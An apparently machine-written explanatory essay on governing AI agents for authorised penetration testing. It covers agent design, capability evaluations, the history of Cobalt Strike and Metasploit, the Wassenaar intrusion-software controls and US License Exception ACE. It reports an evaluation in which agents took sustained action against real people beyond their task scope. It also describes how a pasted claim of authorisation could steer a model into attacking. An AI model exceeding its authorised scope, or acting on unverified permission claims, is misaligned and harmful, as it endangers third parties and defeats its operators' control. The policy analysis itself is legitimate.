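# Can export controls and disclosure norms for hacking tools govern AI agents built for authorised security testing?

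## What is an AI agent for authorised security testing, and why is it dual-use?

An AI agent for authorised security testing is a large language model joined to ordinary software that lets it run security tools and attack a computer system over many steps, with the consent of the system's owner. An AI testing agent, to give it a shorter name, looks for weaknesses so that the owner can repair them before somebody hostile comes across them. Such agents are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. (Export lawyers use the word more narrowly, for things with both civilian and military uses.)

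Two older sets of rules already deal with dangerous knowledge about computers. Export controls restrict sending certain hacking tools abroad. Coordinated disclosure is the custom of reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it, and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. Both developed around things that people write and hand over, such as a program or a bug report. An agent fits neither very well, because thousands of people can direct the same agent at different targets, and its output depends on the target.

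### Flaws, exploits and permission

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software, or in how somebody set it up, that leaves an opening. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw to make the system do what its owner did not intend. Finding flaws and building exploits are separate skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) illustrates the difference. In its example, discovery means reading through a program for a line that could corrupt the computer's memory, and exploit development means working out the exact input that turns the corruption into control of the machine. An attacker needs to do both, while a defender often needs only to find the flaw, although a working exploit is useful proof that the flaw is real.

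A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has permitted in order to find weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares it to a health check at the doctor's. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the British government's guidance for its own digital services, distinguishes it from a vulnerability assessment, which looks for potential weaknesses. A penetration test also attacks the system to gauge how easily an intruder could exploit those weaknesses.

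The owner's permission covers specific systems, methods and dates, which testers call the scope. Under the British guidance, a service team agrees with outside testers when the test will happen and whether it will target staff as well as machines. The team must also get explicit consent from any supplier whose software is involved in the test, because the owner cannot give permission on the supplier's behalf. The testers agree to stop at once if they disrupt the service, and afterwards they report how severe each weakness is. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US standards agency NIST, also recommends keeping a log of what the testers do, working outside office hours and, where possible, testing on a duplicate of the live system.

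A test's legitimacy depends almost entirely on this paperwork, because the technical acts are the same with or without it. A tester is paid to scan a network, get in through a flaw and copy a file as proof. In most countries, doing the same things without the owner's agreement is a crime. Even during an authorised job, a tester can break the law by following a connection from a server that is in scope to a supplier's server that is not.

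"Red-teaming" can mean two different activities. In network security, a red team plays the adversary against an organisation's computers, and sometimes its staff. For AI, NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry defines it as structured testing for flaws in an AI system, often alongside the developers. In practice this often means typing prompts to make a model misbehave, which some experts consider closer to stress testing than to traditional red-teaming, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*. An AI testing agent does the network kind, with the AI as the attacker. Researchers sometimes do both kinds at once, by having a model attack a practice network to find out how dangerous the model is.

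### How an agent carries out a test

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) lists the usual stages of a test as reconnaissance, scanning, identifying vulnerabilities, exploitation, post-exploitation (finding what an intruder could reach once inside) and reporting. Each used to take a good deal of human expertise. Programmers automated parts of this work long ago with tools such as Cauldron, which combined the output of scanners with a map of the network and drew the routes an intruder might take. These tools followed fixed rules, and a person supervised them. A language model adds the ability to read a log, a description of a known flaw or a page of source code and infer what it means for security.

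On its own, a model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, stores the instructions and a record of what has happened so far, detects when the model's text is a request to run a tool, runs the tool, and returns the output to the model. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) explains that this is the standard design for agents in general. Early systems suggested the next step for a human to take, while newer ones take it themselves.

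Suppose a hotel chain wants its booking website tested. It gives the operator (the person or organisation directing the agent) a letter authorising tests on a copy of the site for one week. The letter forbids targeting staff or the card-payment company whose pages the site links to. The operator types the copy's address and these limits into the agent's instructions, then starts the agent.

The model writes a plan and a request for a survey of what the site exposes. The scaffold runs a scanning tool and returns a few hundred lines of output. One line suggests an out-of-date component, so the model proposes a check and the scaffold runs it, but the component has already been patched. The model then tests the booking pages, using two dummy customer accounts that the hotel chain made for the purpose. After several tries, one dummy customer can open the other's reservation. To rule out a fluke,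 the model has the scaffold repeat the step from a fresh session, and the same result confirms the finding. The model goes no further into the reservations and writes up what it did, how serious the flaw is and how to fix it.

The survey also found the payment company's server. Nothing in that server's reply marks it as off limits. The agent leaves it alone only because the model follows instructions that set the limits, or because a programmer built the scaffold to refuse any address outside a fixed list. The scaffold refuses those addresses even if the model fails to follow its instructions.

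Real tests run far longer than this, and agents have tended to struggle with long tasks. They have to interpret output in many formats, keep to a coherent strategy over many steps, and judge when to abandon a line of attack. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) covers two systems designed to help. In one, a planning agent scouts the target and then sends in specialist subagents. The other, EnIGMA, gives the model a debugger and a network connection that stays open between steps. In both cases the gain comes from the scaffold, so how dangerous an agent is depends on its scaffold as well as its model.

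### Three forms of release

Developers release these agents in three main forms, which differ in who holds each part and therefore in who could notice or stop misuse.

| Form of release | Who builds it | Where it runs | Who operates it | Who can see a use | Who can stop a use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open scaffold calling someone else's model | Scaffold authors; a separate AI company makes the model | Scaffold on the operator's computer, model on the company's | Anyone with the code and an account | The model company, in part | The model company, by refusing requests or closing the account |
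| Agent with open weights | Model developer, often with separate scaffold authors | The operator's own or rented computers | Anyone with enough hardware | The operator | The operator |
| Hosted agent | The provider | The provider's computers | The provider's customers | The provider | The provider |

*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) is an example of an open scaffold. It provides the code for a minimal agent, meant for researchers who want to compare models under the same conditions, along with recorded test runs and a tool for replaying them. The agent uses LiteLLM, a software layer that lets one program call many different models, which is convenient for research. Happe and Cito cannot see what people do with their code. The company behind the model sees the text that passes through it and can refuse requests, but LiteLLM makes it easy for an operator who is turned away to switch to another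 company's model or to one on their own machine.

A model that runs on the operator's own machine is one with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model unobserved and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing requests. No one can recall the weights after publication. How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian named two Chinese releases of June 2026, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, as evidence that strong hacking ability was no longer confined to one American company, though he conceded that they did not prove parity with Anthropic's best. He is Mozilla's chief technology officer and was arguing against a government shutdown of Anthropic's models, so he had reason to stress the point. The survey of security agents also includes Perses, a system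 its makers used to test whether small local models can match frontier ones at one narrow task, gaining higher privileges on a machine.

With a hosted agent, the provider runs both the model and the scaffold. It can see the agent's commands and the addresses they go to, and it could require proof that the customer owns a target before the agent starts. It can also shut off access for everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. The US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from those models, and Krikorian recounts that the company disabled them for all customers because it saw no other way to comply in time.

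Even here, the provider does not see everything. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers have been running their agents on cheap open models or on hosted models they access through illegal resellers. When access is resold, the provider sees a paying account but does not know who is operating the agent.

### What agents can do in late 2026

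Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability with two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. In a cyber range, the agent must link many steps together to attack a simulated network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network.

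AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. At those prices, an operator can afford to fail often and to try many networks.

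This doesn't necessarily show what any customer could do to any company, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders probably matters most, since a real intruder who acts conspicuously for 15 hours risks being noticed.

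Results on real products are more mixed. The testing company Irregular tested models against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, another model from the same company. Success on the medium challenges rose from 15% to 30%, which still leaves most of them unsolved.

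Epoch AI's June 2026 study of Mythos Preview distinguishes building exploits from finding flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measures of exploit building, into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. It was much less sure about the model's lead in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and more searching finds more flaws whichever model does it. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI scanners had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Newer models have since advanced the frontier, but the distinction remains important for any rule that treats knowledge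 of a flaw differently from a working exploit.

### The same agent in different hands

Defenders have benefited from these abilities. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in a single release. The AI Security Institute describes another case, in which a frontier model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. Finding it cost under £150, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

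Attackers use the same kind of software. In November 2026 the NCSC said that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by people using agent frameworks "originally designed for red teaming", of which Artex was the most prominent, as Martin reports. The agency said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools the agents ran gave a typical attacker no new capability, but that the agents were quicker, cheaper and more exhaustive. They were also noisy, and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might prioritise stealth. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had argued in September that attackers would benefit more than defenders, at least for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

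An agent cannot independently tell these two groups apart. Permission is set out in a contract between people, and it reaches the model, if at all, as a sentence in the instructions. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a comparison of automated testing systems, reproduces the instructions for two simple agents that its researchers built. Under a heading that marks it as the highest priority, the text states that the model is in a legal, isolated practice range and that "all operations have been explicitly authorized". That was true in the experiment, but an attacker could paste in the same paragraph. A model can judge whether a claim of permission is plausible, and a signed letter is more convincing than a bare assertion, but an attacker could forge one. Checking the letter requires someone outside the conversation who can telephone the target's owner.

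Genuine permission also doesn't ensure that an agent stays within it. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of its evaluations.

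## What do earlier hacking tools show about release and misuse?

Security testers had been publishing and selling attack software for some twenty years before AI agents arrived, and criminals used much of it too. The two best-known products, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, allow a comparison of open and restricted release. Anyone can download Metasploit's core software, while Cobalt Strike's seller checks every buyer.

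### An open tool and a restricted one

Metasploit packages exploits in a standard form. The operator picks one that fits a flaw in the target, enters the target's address and chooses a payload, the program that runs on the target if the exploit works. Testers therefore don't have to find other people's code and adapt it by hand. The security company Rapid7 owns Metasploit, gives away the core framework and sells a version with more automation. Export rules affect some packaged editions, and Rapid7 (2015) warned that it might refuse requests for a key from people outside the United States and Canada.

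Attackers of every skill level use Metasploit, a free hacking framework. In The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, gave the example of Turla, a sophisticated hacking group that had used Metasploit for two years to get its first foothold in a network. If the break-in failed, the defenders found only traces of a widely used tool, which didn't point to Turla.

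Cobalt Strike, developed in 2012, is a tool for use after a break-in. It installs a small program called Beacon on the victim's machine, and Beacon carries out commands from a control server that the attacker runs. Red teams use it to imitate a skilled intruder. Its seller, Fortra, says the product is meant to differ little from the malware it emulates.

Fortra therefore screens every order and trial request. It checks foreign customers against US government lists of prohibited parties, and asks whether the buyer has a plausible use for the product. The trial version is worse at evading defences, and the licensed version marks the files it generates with a customer identifier. The original seller, Strategic Cyber, described one case in which a detective in a small-town police department asked for a trial. The department was real, so an identity check alone would have let the request through,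 but the company refused because it couldn't see why the department would need such a tool. An oddly written follow-up then arrived from the same address under the name "Minolta Copier". Somebody had apparently hacked the police printer and was using it to send email.

Vetting could not control copies that had already left the seller. Criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike and removed the licence checks, and the source code also leaked. According to the UK's National Crime Agency, pirated copies had been circulating on illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s. The agency added that the training guides and videos supplied with the legal product helped criminals with little skill or money use the tool.

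Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike did serious damage. The most quoted figure comes from Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), which linked ransomware families associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The figure counts attacks by those families and doesn't establish that each one required Cobalt Strike. Microsoft also named Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica among the victims of cracked copies, and had seen people acting for the Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Iranian governments use them.

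### Taking the copies down

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share threat information, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. They identified the servers and notified the internet providers hosting them, which could take them offline. Microsoft and Fortra also made copyright claims, because the criminals had altered and reused their code.

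In the last week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency led a police operation against 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline. These figures do not include servers the police had not found or show how soon the criminals rented new ones.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* also reports that Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains, and that a server now stayed up, on average, for under a week after detection in the United States and for under two weeks across the world as a whole. These figures come from Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike.

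Outside counts also show a decline, but it came later and is harder to interpret. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributed just over half of the control servers for offensive tools to Cobalt Strike in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. The company, which sells information about threats, said the share fell partly because of a slight drop in Cobalt Strike and partly because it had decided to track more tools. Metasploit came second, with over 10%. Both shares may include legitimate testers' servers, so they aren't a direct test of Fortra's claim about illicit copies.

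*Botnet Threat Update* (2026) from Spamhaus, which tracks servers used by attackers, shows a steeper fall, from 3,451 Cobalt Strike servers in the second half of 2025 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026. The earlier number may be unusually high, because *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a brief surge of these servers on one new company's networks in December 2025. Spamhaus left open whether police work or a change in attackers' preferences explained the drop.

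Meanwhile Sliver, a free and open-source alternative, rose from 1,904 servers to 3,008 and ranked first. Some attackers probably moved from the restricted tool to the open one. But Sliver gained 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341, so even if every new Sliver server belonged to a former Cobalt Strike user, switching would account for less than half of the loss. Some of the other users may have moved to different tools or stopped. Server counts can't show how many attackers switched, since one attacker may run many servers, and control servers of all kinds fell by 30% over the same period.

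Other sellers have learned from Cobalt Strike's troubles. *Nighthawk* describes how the British company MDSec sells a competing product of the same name. MDSec requires customers to buy at least three licences, which rules out most individuals, asks who ultimately owns the buying company, and watermarks every build. Most importantly, prospective customers can try Nighthawk only in a lab on MDSec's own machines. MDSec reported no abuse, but conceded that any licensing system can be cracked. It was also annoyed that the security company Proofpoint had captured Nighthawk during a legitimate test, taken it apart and published some of its methods for evading detection. Even a seller that vets its customers perfectly can lose secrets this way, because using the tool puts part of it on somebody else's computer.

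### The argument over publishing attack tools

Restricted tools leak, but that doesn't mean people should publish everything. Security professionals have argued for years, often angrily and on Twitter, about whether to publish offensive tools. In 2019 Andrew Thompson, of the incident-response company Mandiant, wrote that there was "no viable justification" for releasing them openly on the internet.

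A reply, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), argues for publishing these tools. Companies need to know whether an attack would work on their own systems, and a free tool lets them check without paying a consultant. Newcomers learn from the code. Popular tools also become easy to detect, because every seller of defensive software studies them. The post's example is Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows. The program's author published it after somebody stole it from him at a conference in Russia, and many defensive products now counter it strongly.

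The post also argues that secrecy fails even for the best-resourced organisations. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole hacking tools from the US National Security Agency and put them online. The leak seems a better argument against relying on secrecy than for publishing such tools. As the post concedes, criminals reused some of the leaked exploits in large attacks, and only organisations that had installed the patches in time escaped.

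Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer at Mandiant, accepted much of this but still thought that publication did harm. In *Security community tools help intruders*, he argued that defenders try to make intrusions expensive, and that testers undo this work by saving attackers the cost of developing their own tools. Techniques once known to a few elite groups become available to petty criminals. Shared tools also make it harder to work out who was behind an attack, as with Turla. Bejtlich saw little point in asking testers to keep their work private, so he asked them to publish ways of detecting and blocking each new tool along with it.

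Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can act on what they learn. Daniel Miessler, a security writer who generally favours publication, argued in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* that a tool helps a company that can fix something after seeing it work, but a company with nobody to do the fixing bears the risk and gets none of the benefit. He quoted a 2018 Gartner survey of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, in which 35% had no cybersecurity staff. The share is presumably higher among smaller organisations. Publication could therefore be good for banks and bad for village councils, and an overall verdict would depend on how one weighs them.

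### What the studies can measure

Litvak tried to bring data to the argument in *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020). He described a tool that compiled open-source attack libraries in many ways, recorded the patterns of machine code, and searched for them in Intezer's malware database. Compilers turn the same source code into different machine code depending on their version and settings, so a search for one pattern would miss many copies. The method could find borrowed code inside a larger program, which ordinary incident reports often miss.

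Litvak checked 80 projects this way against thousands of malware samples already attributed to particular groups, and added 29 script-based tools from published reports. The most widely adopted were remote-access programs and libraries for memory injection, which hide malicious code inside another running program. *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (2020) found the same injection library in malware from the North Korean group Lazarus, in the criminal malware Trickbot and in three others. Some attackers had pasted the code in without understanding it and left identifying text behind, while more capable ones customised it.

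This is good evidence that attackers borrow published code, and that not only amateurs do so, but it doesn't measure the rate of harm. The samples come from attacks that somebody caught and attributed, and the rise in references to open-source tools since 2015 could partly reflect more companies writing more reports. The study also helped defenders, since searching for one borrowed library led Intezer to Lazarus samples that almost no antivirus product had flagged. Litvak questioned how beneficial the all-in-one tools were, but said that hard data on the benefits was missing.

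Recorded Future's *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* counted 161 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2025, of which 42% (about 68) had a public proof-of-concept exploit. To judge whether publishing exploit code is associated with attacks, we would also need the percentage for vulnerabilities that nobody attacked. The association would be strong if only 2% of those had public exploits, but there would be none if 42% did.

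Even a strong association between published exploits and attacks wouldn't show that publication causes attacks. Researchers tend to write exploits for widely used products, which attackers would target anyway, and they sometimes reconstruct an exploit from an attack already under way. A study of the effect would need the date of each patch, publication and attack, and would have to compare flaws that were about equally attractive to attackers. To measure how often attacks occur, it would also have to account for public exploits making attacks easier to recognise and count.

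None of these datasets can show what the attackers would have done without the tool. A state agency could probably have written its own, given time. A small criminal gang might have bought another product, made do with something worse or given up. Police action sometimes provides partial evidence. After officers disrupted LummaC2, a program for stealing passwords and other data, Recorded Future found that Vidar and other rivals filled part of the gap. The Cobalt Strike figures also fit partial replacement, which suggests that removing a tool hinders attackers to some extent, though taking down a tool already in use is different from deciding never to publish it.

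### AI testing agents in attackers' hands

The evidence about AI testing agents is newer and varies widely in quality. HexStrike AI, an open scaffold released in 2025, connects a language model to more than 150 existing security tools. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that people on underground forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages traffic into company networks. Some claimed to have succeeded and offered vulnerable machines for sale. The posts show that criminals noticed the tool quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it worked, because people selling access have an incentive to exaggerate.

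A Chinese group called Cyberspike released the AI agent Villager on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, with no checks on who could download it. Users downloaded it about 10,000 times in roughly two months. In September 2025 the AI security company Straiker warned that attackers could adopt Villager as they had adopted Cobalt Strike. Straiker inferred this from what the agent could do and how easily anyone could get it. Download counts include researchers, curious programmers and automated systems that copy the whole library, so they are a poor guide to the number of attackers.

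Observed attacks came later. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a regularly updated catalogue of attackers' methods, now lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder used publicly available tools. That case involved general AI assistance and ordinary tools, not a purpose-built testing agent running the attack. The NCSC's November 2026 warning about Artex is more relevant because it drew on reports from organisations attacked by people using red-teaming agents. Even so, the NCSC saw gains in speed and thoroughness rather than new capability. The National Crime Agency judged the effect of pirated Cobalt Strike to be more serious, and said it had made it easier for criminals with little or no technical expertise to launch damaging attacks.

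### When the tool supplies the skill

Someone using Metasploit still has to know which exploit to choose and what to do when it fails. Patrick Fussell, who runs IBM's adversary simulation team, argues in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that this requirement used to protect defenders. After somebody published a technique, less experienced attackers had to read about it, build a practice lab and work through their mistakes, which gave defenders time to prepare. A model trained on the same publications can do much of that work for attackers. Fussell argues from experience rather than measurements, but his argument fits how agents operate, because an agent reads the error message when an exploit fails and tries something else.

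If he is right, an old argument for publishing is weaker. Publishing a technique without a finished tool used to be a compromise, since it informed experts but left novices with work to do. An agent may turn the description into working code in an afternoon. Fussell expects researchers to respond by moving their best work into invitation-only groups. That would slow some attackers, but it would also exclude newcomers and defenders without the right contacts, whom open publication was supposed to help.

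Agents can also improve after release without updates from their developers. Whoever stole Cobalt Strike got a fixed version, which defenders had time to study. An open scaffold gets better whenever its operator connects it to a stronger model. Litvak's detection method depends on attackers reusing code, so it would find less if a model wrote new code for each target. Agents that mostly run standard tools remain easier to detect, which may be one reason the NCSC found them noisy.

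Hosting an agent gives its seller a form of control that Cobalt Strike's seller never had. MDSec keeps trial users on its own machines so that they have no copy to steal, and a company that hosts an agent can do this for every customer for as long as they use it. An attacker could then no longer rely on cracking an old copy, and would need to get and keep an account or break into the hosting company.

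## Which hacking tools do export controls cover, and what do they leave out?

Fortra and MDSec vet their customers by choice, but governments can also block some of the same sales through export controls. Exporters need a licence to send a controlled item abroad unless an exception applies, and the government can refuse to grant one. For hacking tools, the controls cover software that builds, delivers or directs an attack program, but they mostly leave out the attack program itself, anything already published, and hacking sold as a service.

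### How the controls came about

Most of these controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was founded in 1996 and has 42 member states that keep shared lists of weapons and dual-use items. It covers only the transfer of listed items, not their development, possession or use, as Korzak (2025) explains in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*. Members change the lists by consensus, and each applies them through its own law. The United States, Russia and almost all EU countries belong, but China and Israel don't.

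After the Arab Spring of 2011, reports emerged that Western companies, including Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team, had supplied surveillance technology to governments accused of using it against dissidents. France and the United Kingdom proposed new entries for the dual-use list, and the Wassenaar members adopted them in December 2013. The two entries covered equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale and tools for "intrusion software". Only the entry on intrusion software caused much argument, which went on for years.

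The members define intrusion software as software specifically designed or adapted to evade monitoring tools or to overcome the protections of a computer or other networked device. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The EU adopted the new entries in October 2014, and they took effect at the end of that year. The United States doesn't adopt Wassenaar changes automatically. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US rules on dual-use exports, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS published a draft rule on 20 May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), critics said that the wording covered more than its drafters intended, that the rule would burden legitimate business with licence applications,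 and that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple security research.

Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019), in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, give some of the critics' examples. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's software might have to wait for a licence before warning the company. The victim of a malware attack might need a licence before showing the infected device to a forensic specialist abroad. BIS published 32 answers to frequently asked questions to reassure people, but the answers drew more objections.

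On 1 March 2016 Penny Pritzker, then Secretary of Commerce, told industry groups that the United States would not implement the intrusion-software controls and would seek their removal from the Wassenaar list. A first attempt to renegotiate the controls failed that year, but in December 2017 the members agreed to keep them in a narrower form. They changed looser wording about the "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it to "command and control". They also added a note excluding software designed only to provide basic updates and, most importantly for researchers, another excluding technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

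In these controls, vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Neither term covers mentioning a flaw to a colleague in casual conversation.

The United States adopted the amended entries in an interim rule in October 2021. The rule took effect in March 2022, and BIS revised it in a final rule that May. For about seven years, European exporters had needed licences for tools that these entries did not yet cover in American law.

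### What the entries control

The entries have a two-step structure that confuses almost everyone at first. They define intrusion software, but then they control the things around it and leave the intrusion software itself alone. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs*, a guide from 2022, explains the main American entries:

- 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software.
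- 4A005 covers systems and equipment for the same purposes.
- 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" means specific information, such as designs, source code or manuals.

Other entries cover software and technology for making the controlled tools. In a product such as Cobalt Strike, the Beacon program on the victim's machine resembles intrusion software, and the program that sends commands to Beacon resembles the software 4D004 describes.

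Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports, from conversations with experts who worked on the text of the controls, that controlling malware itself would have hindered researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples. The drafters therefore targeted the equipment that a spyware company sells to a government, which researchers have less need to share.

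BIS applies the distinction quite generously. A researcher can privately send a working exploit to a foreign software company without a licence, even if neither side intends to publish it. Companies that apply for a licence don't have to give the government details of unpatched flaws. Attack programs that also deliver or command other attack programs fit both halves of the definition, but BIS treats them as intrusion software, which leaves them outside the entries. Exploits made for military use can still fall under the separate, stricter American arms export rules.

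Other governments interpret the same Wassenaar text differently. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, a guide from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that some apply the controls to software flaws and exploits unless the transfer is part of vulnerability disclosure. They cite British guidance from 2015. A company that sells exploits for use in spyware also told them that the controls covered its exports. An exploit could therefore need a licence to leave one Wassenaar country but not another.

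Even under the American interpretation, unpublished instructions for making an exploit may need a licence, although the finished exploit does not. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that this defeated the purpose of exempting exploits. They said that researchers learn little from a sample exploit alone, and that the entries controlled what researchers do need, namely the instructions and the tools that automate finding flaws and building exploits.

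In the same paper, Bratus and colleagues argued that the definition of intrusion software described ordinary programming. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts and alters running programs, and developers use it to apply security patches and monitor software. BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how the operating system ran. They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, roughly software that sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of its user or administrator. That definition would have fitted the worry about dissidents much better, but would have missed sabotage tools, which need not send data out.

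Privacy International responded to such worries by saying that the controls cover only items "specially designed" for a controlled purpose, so they exclude general tools that attackers happen to find useful. That probably exempts Detours. But the organisation conceded that most countries had no definition of "specially designed", and it left open whether the controls would cover commercial penetration-testing products, which are designed to deliver exploits.

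### Published tools, services and encryption

The EAR does not cover publicly available software and technology, including free tools posted for everyone and material taught in university catalogue courses open to the public. Research that the researcher intends to publish may qualify for a similar exemption. Privacy International mentioned Metasploit when discussing the equivalent Wassenaar exemption and noted that smaller and independent researchers rely on such tools.

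The exemption makes sense because it protects open research, and licensing the export of something that anyone abroad can download would be futile. But it also means that a developer can publish a tool for anyone to use, including criminals, without a licence, while a seller who keeps the same tool private and checks each buyer is subject to the controls.

Services are outside the EAR too. BIS says that hacking "as that term is generally understood" is not within its jurisdiction, except where somebody also exports controlled hardware, software or technical data. The guidance works through the case of an American tester with foreign clients:

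- If she runs her software from a server in the United States, she has exported nothing and needs no licence. (This answer matters a good deal for hosted AI agents.)
- If she runs a program on the client's own machines abroad, that isn't necessarily an export, but downloading controlled software onto the client's network first could be.
- If she takes the software abroad on her laptop, a separate exception for tools of the trade usually covers her, though not in every country.

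Bromley and Brockmann found that European governments disagree about who the exporter is when a customer uses software on somebody else's server, and about whether using it without downloading it is an export at all. They found a similar gap for hackers-for-hire, who may break into a computer for a foreign client without sending any controlled item across a border. Germany has controlled technical support for previously exported surveillance tools since 2015. Switzerland instead has a law on private security services, which requires companies to notify the authorities of such work abroad and prohibits some of it.

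4D004 does not cover much penetration-testing software, because the American rules class it as encryption software. Testing tools often encrypt files and the traffic between the tester and the target, and some crack passwords. An older entry for encryption software, 5D002, covers these functions and takes precedence as long as they are present and usable. If the manufacturer removes or securely disables the encryption, the product can fall under 4D004 instead. Source code for the attack functions can also fall under the newer entries when a company exports it separately from the encryption code.

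Encryption products have their own licence exception, called ENC. Exporters who knew that somebody would misuse their product could not use the new exception for hacking tools, but ENC at first had no such bar, so a seller could have added encryption to a hacking tool and exported it under ENC instead. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2022), closed this loophole by adding the same bar to ENC for penetration-testing tools, code-breaking products and automated tools that analyse and respond to vulnerabilities.

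### License Exception ACE, step by step

Suppose an American company sells a program for delivering exploits. The program is unpublished and contains no encryption, so 4D004 applies. The company may still be able to export it without applying for a licence, under License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The steps below follow eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the government's online text of the exception as of August 2026.

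1. Where is the program going? ACE never covers Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which contain embargoed countries and those that the United States designates as supporters of terrorism.
2. Is the recipient part of a government, or acting for one? If so, ACE is unavailable for any country in Groups D:1 to D:5, which the United States lists over concerns about national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. There are narrow allowances for a few friendly countries on those lists (in 2021 they were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan), for example to help a national incident-response team.
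3. If the recipient is private, what is the program for? In most of the world the purpose doesn't matter at this step. In D:1 and D:5 countries, China among them, ACE covers subsidiaries of American companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers and civilian medical institutions. It covers other private recipients there only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
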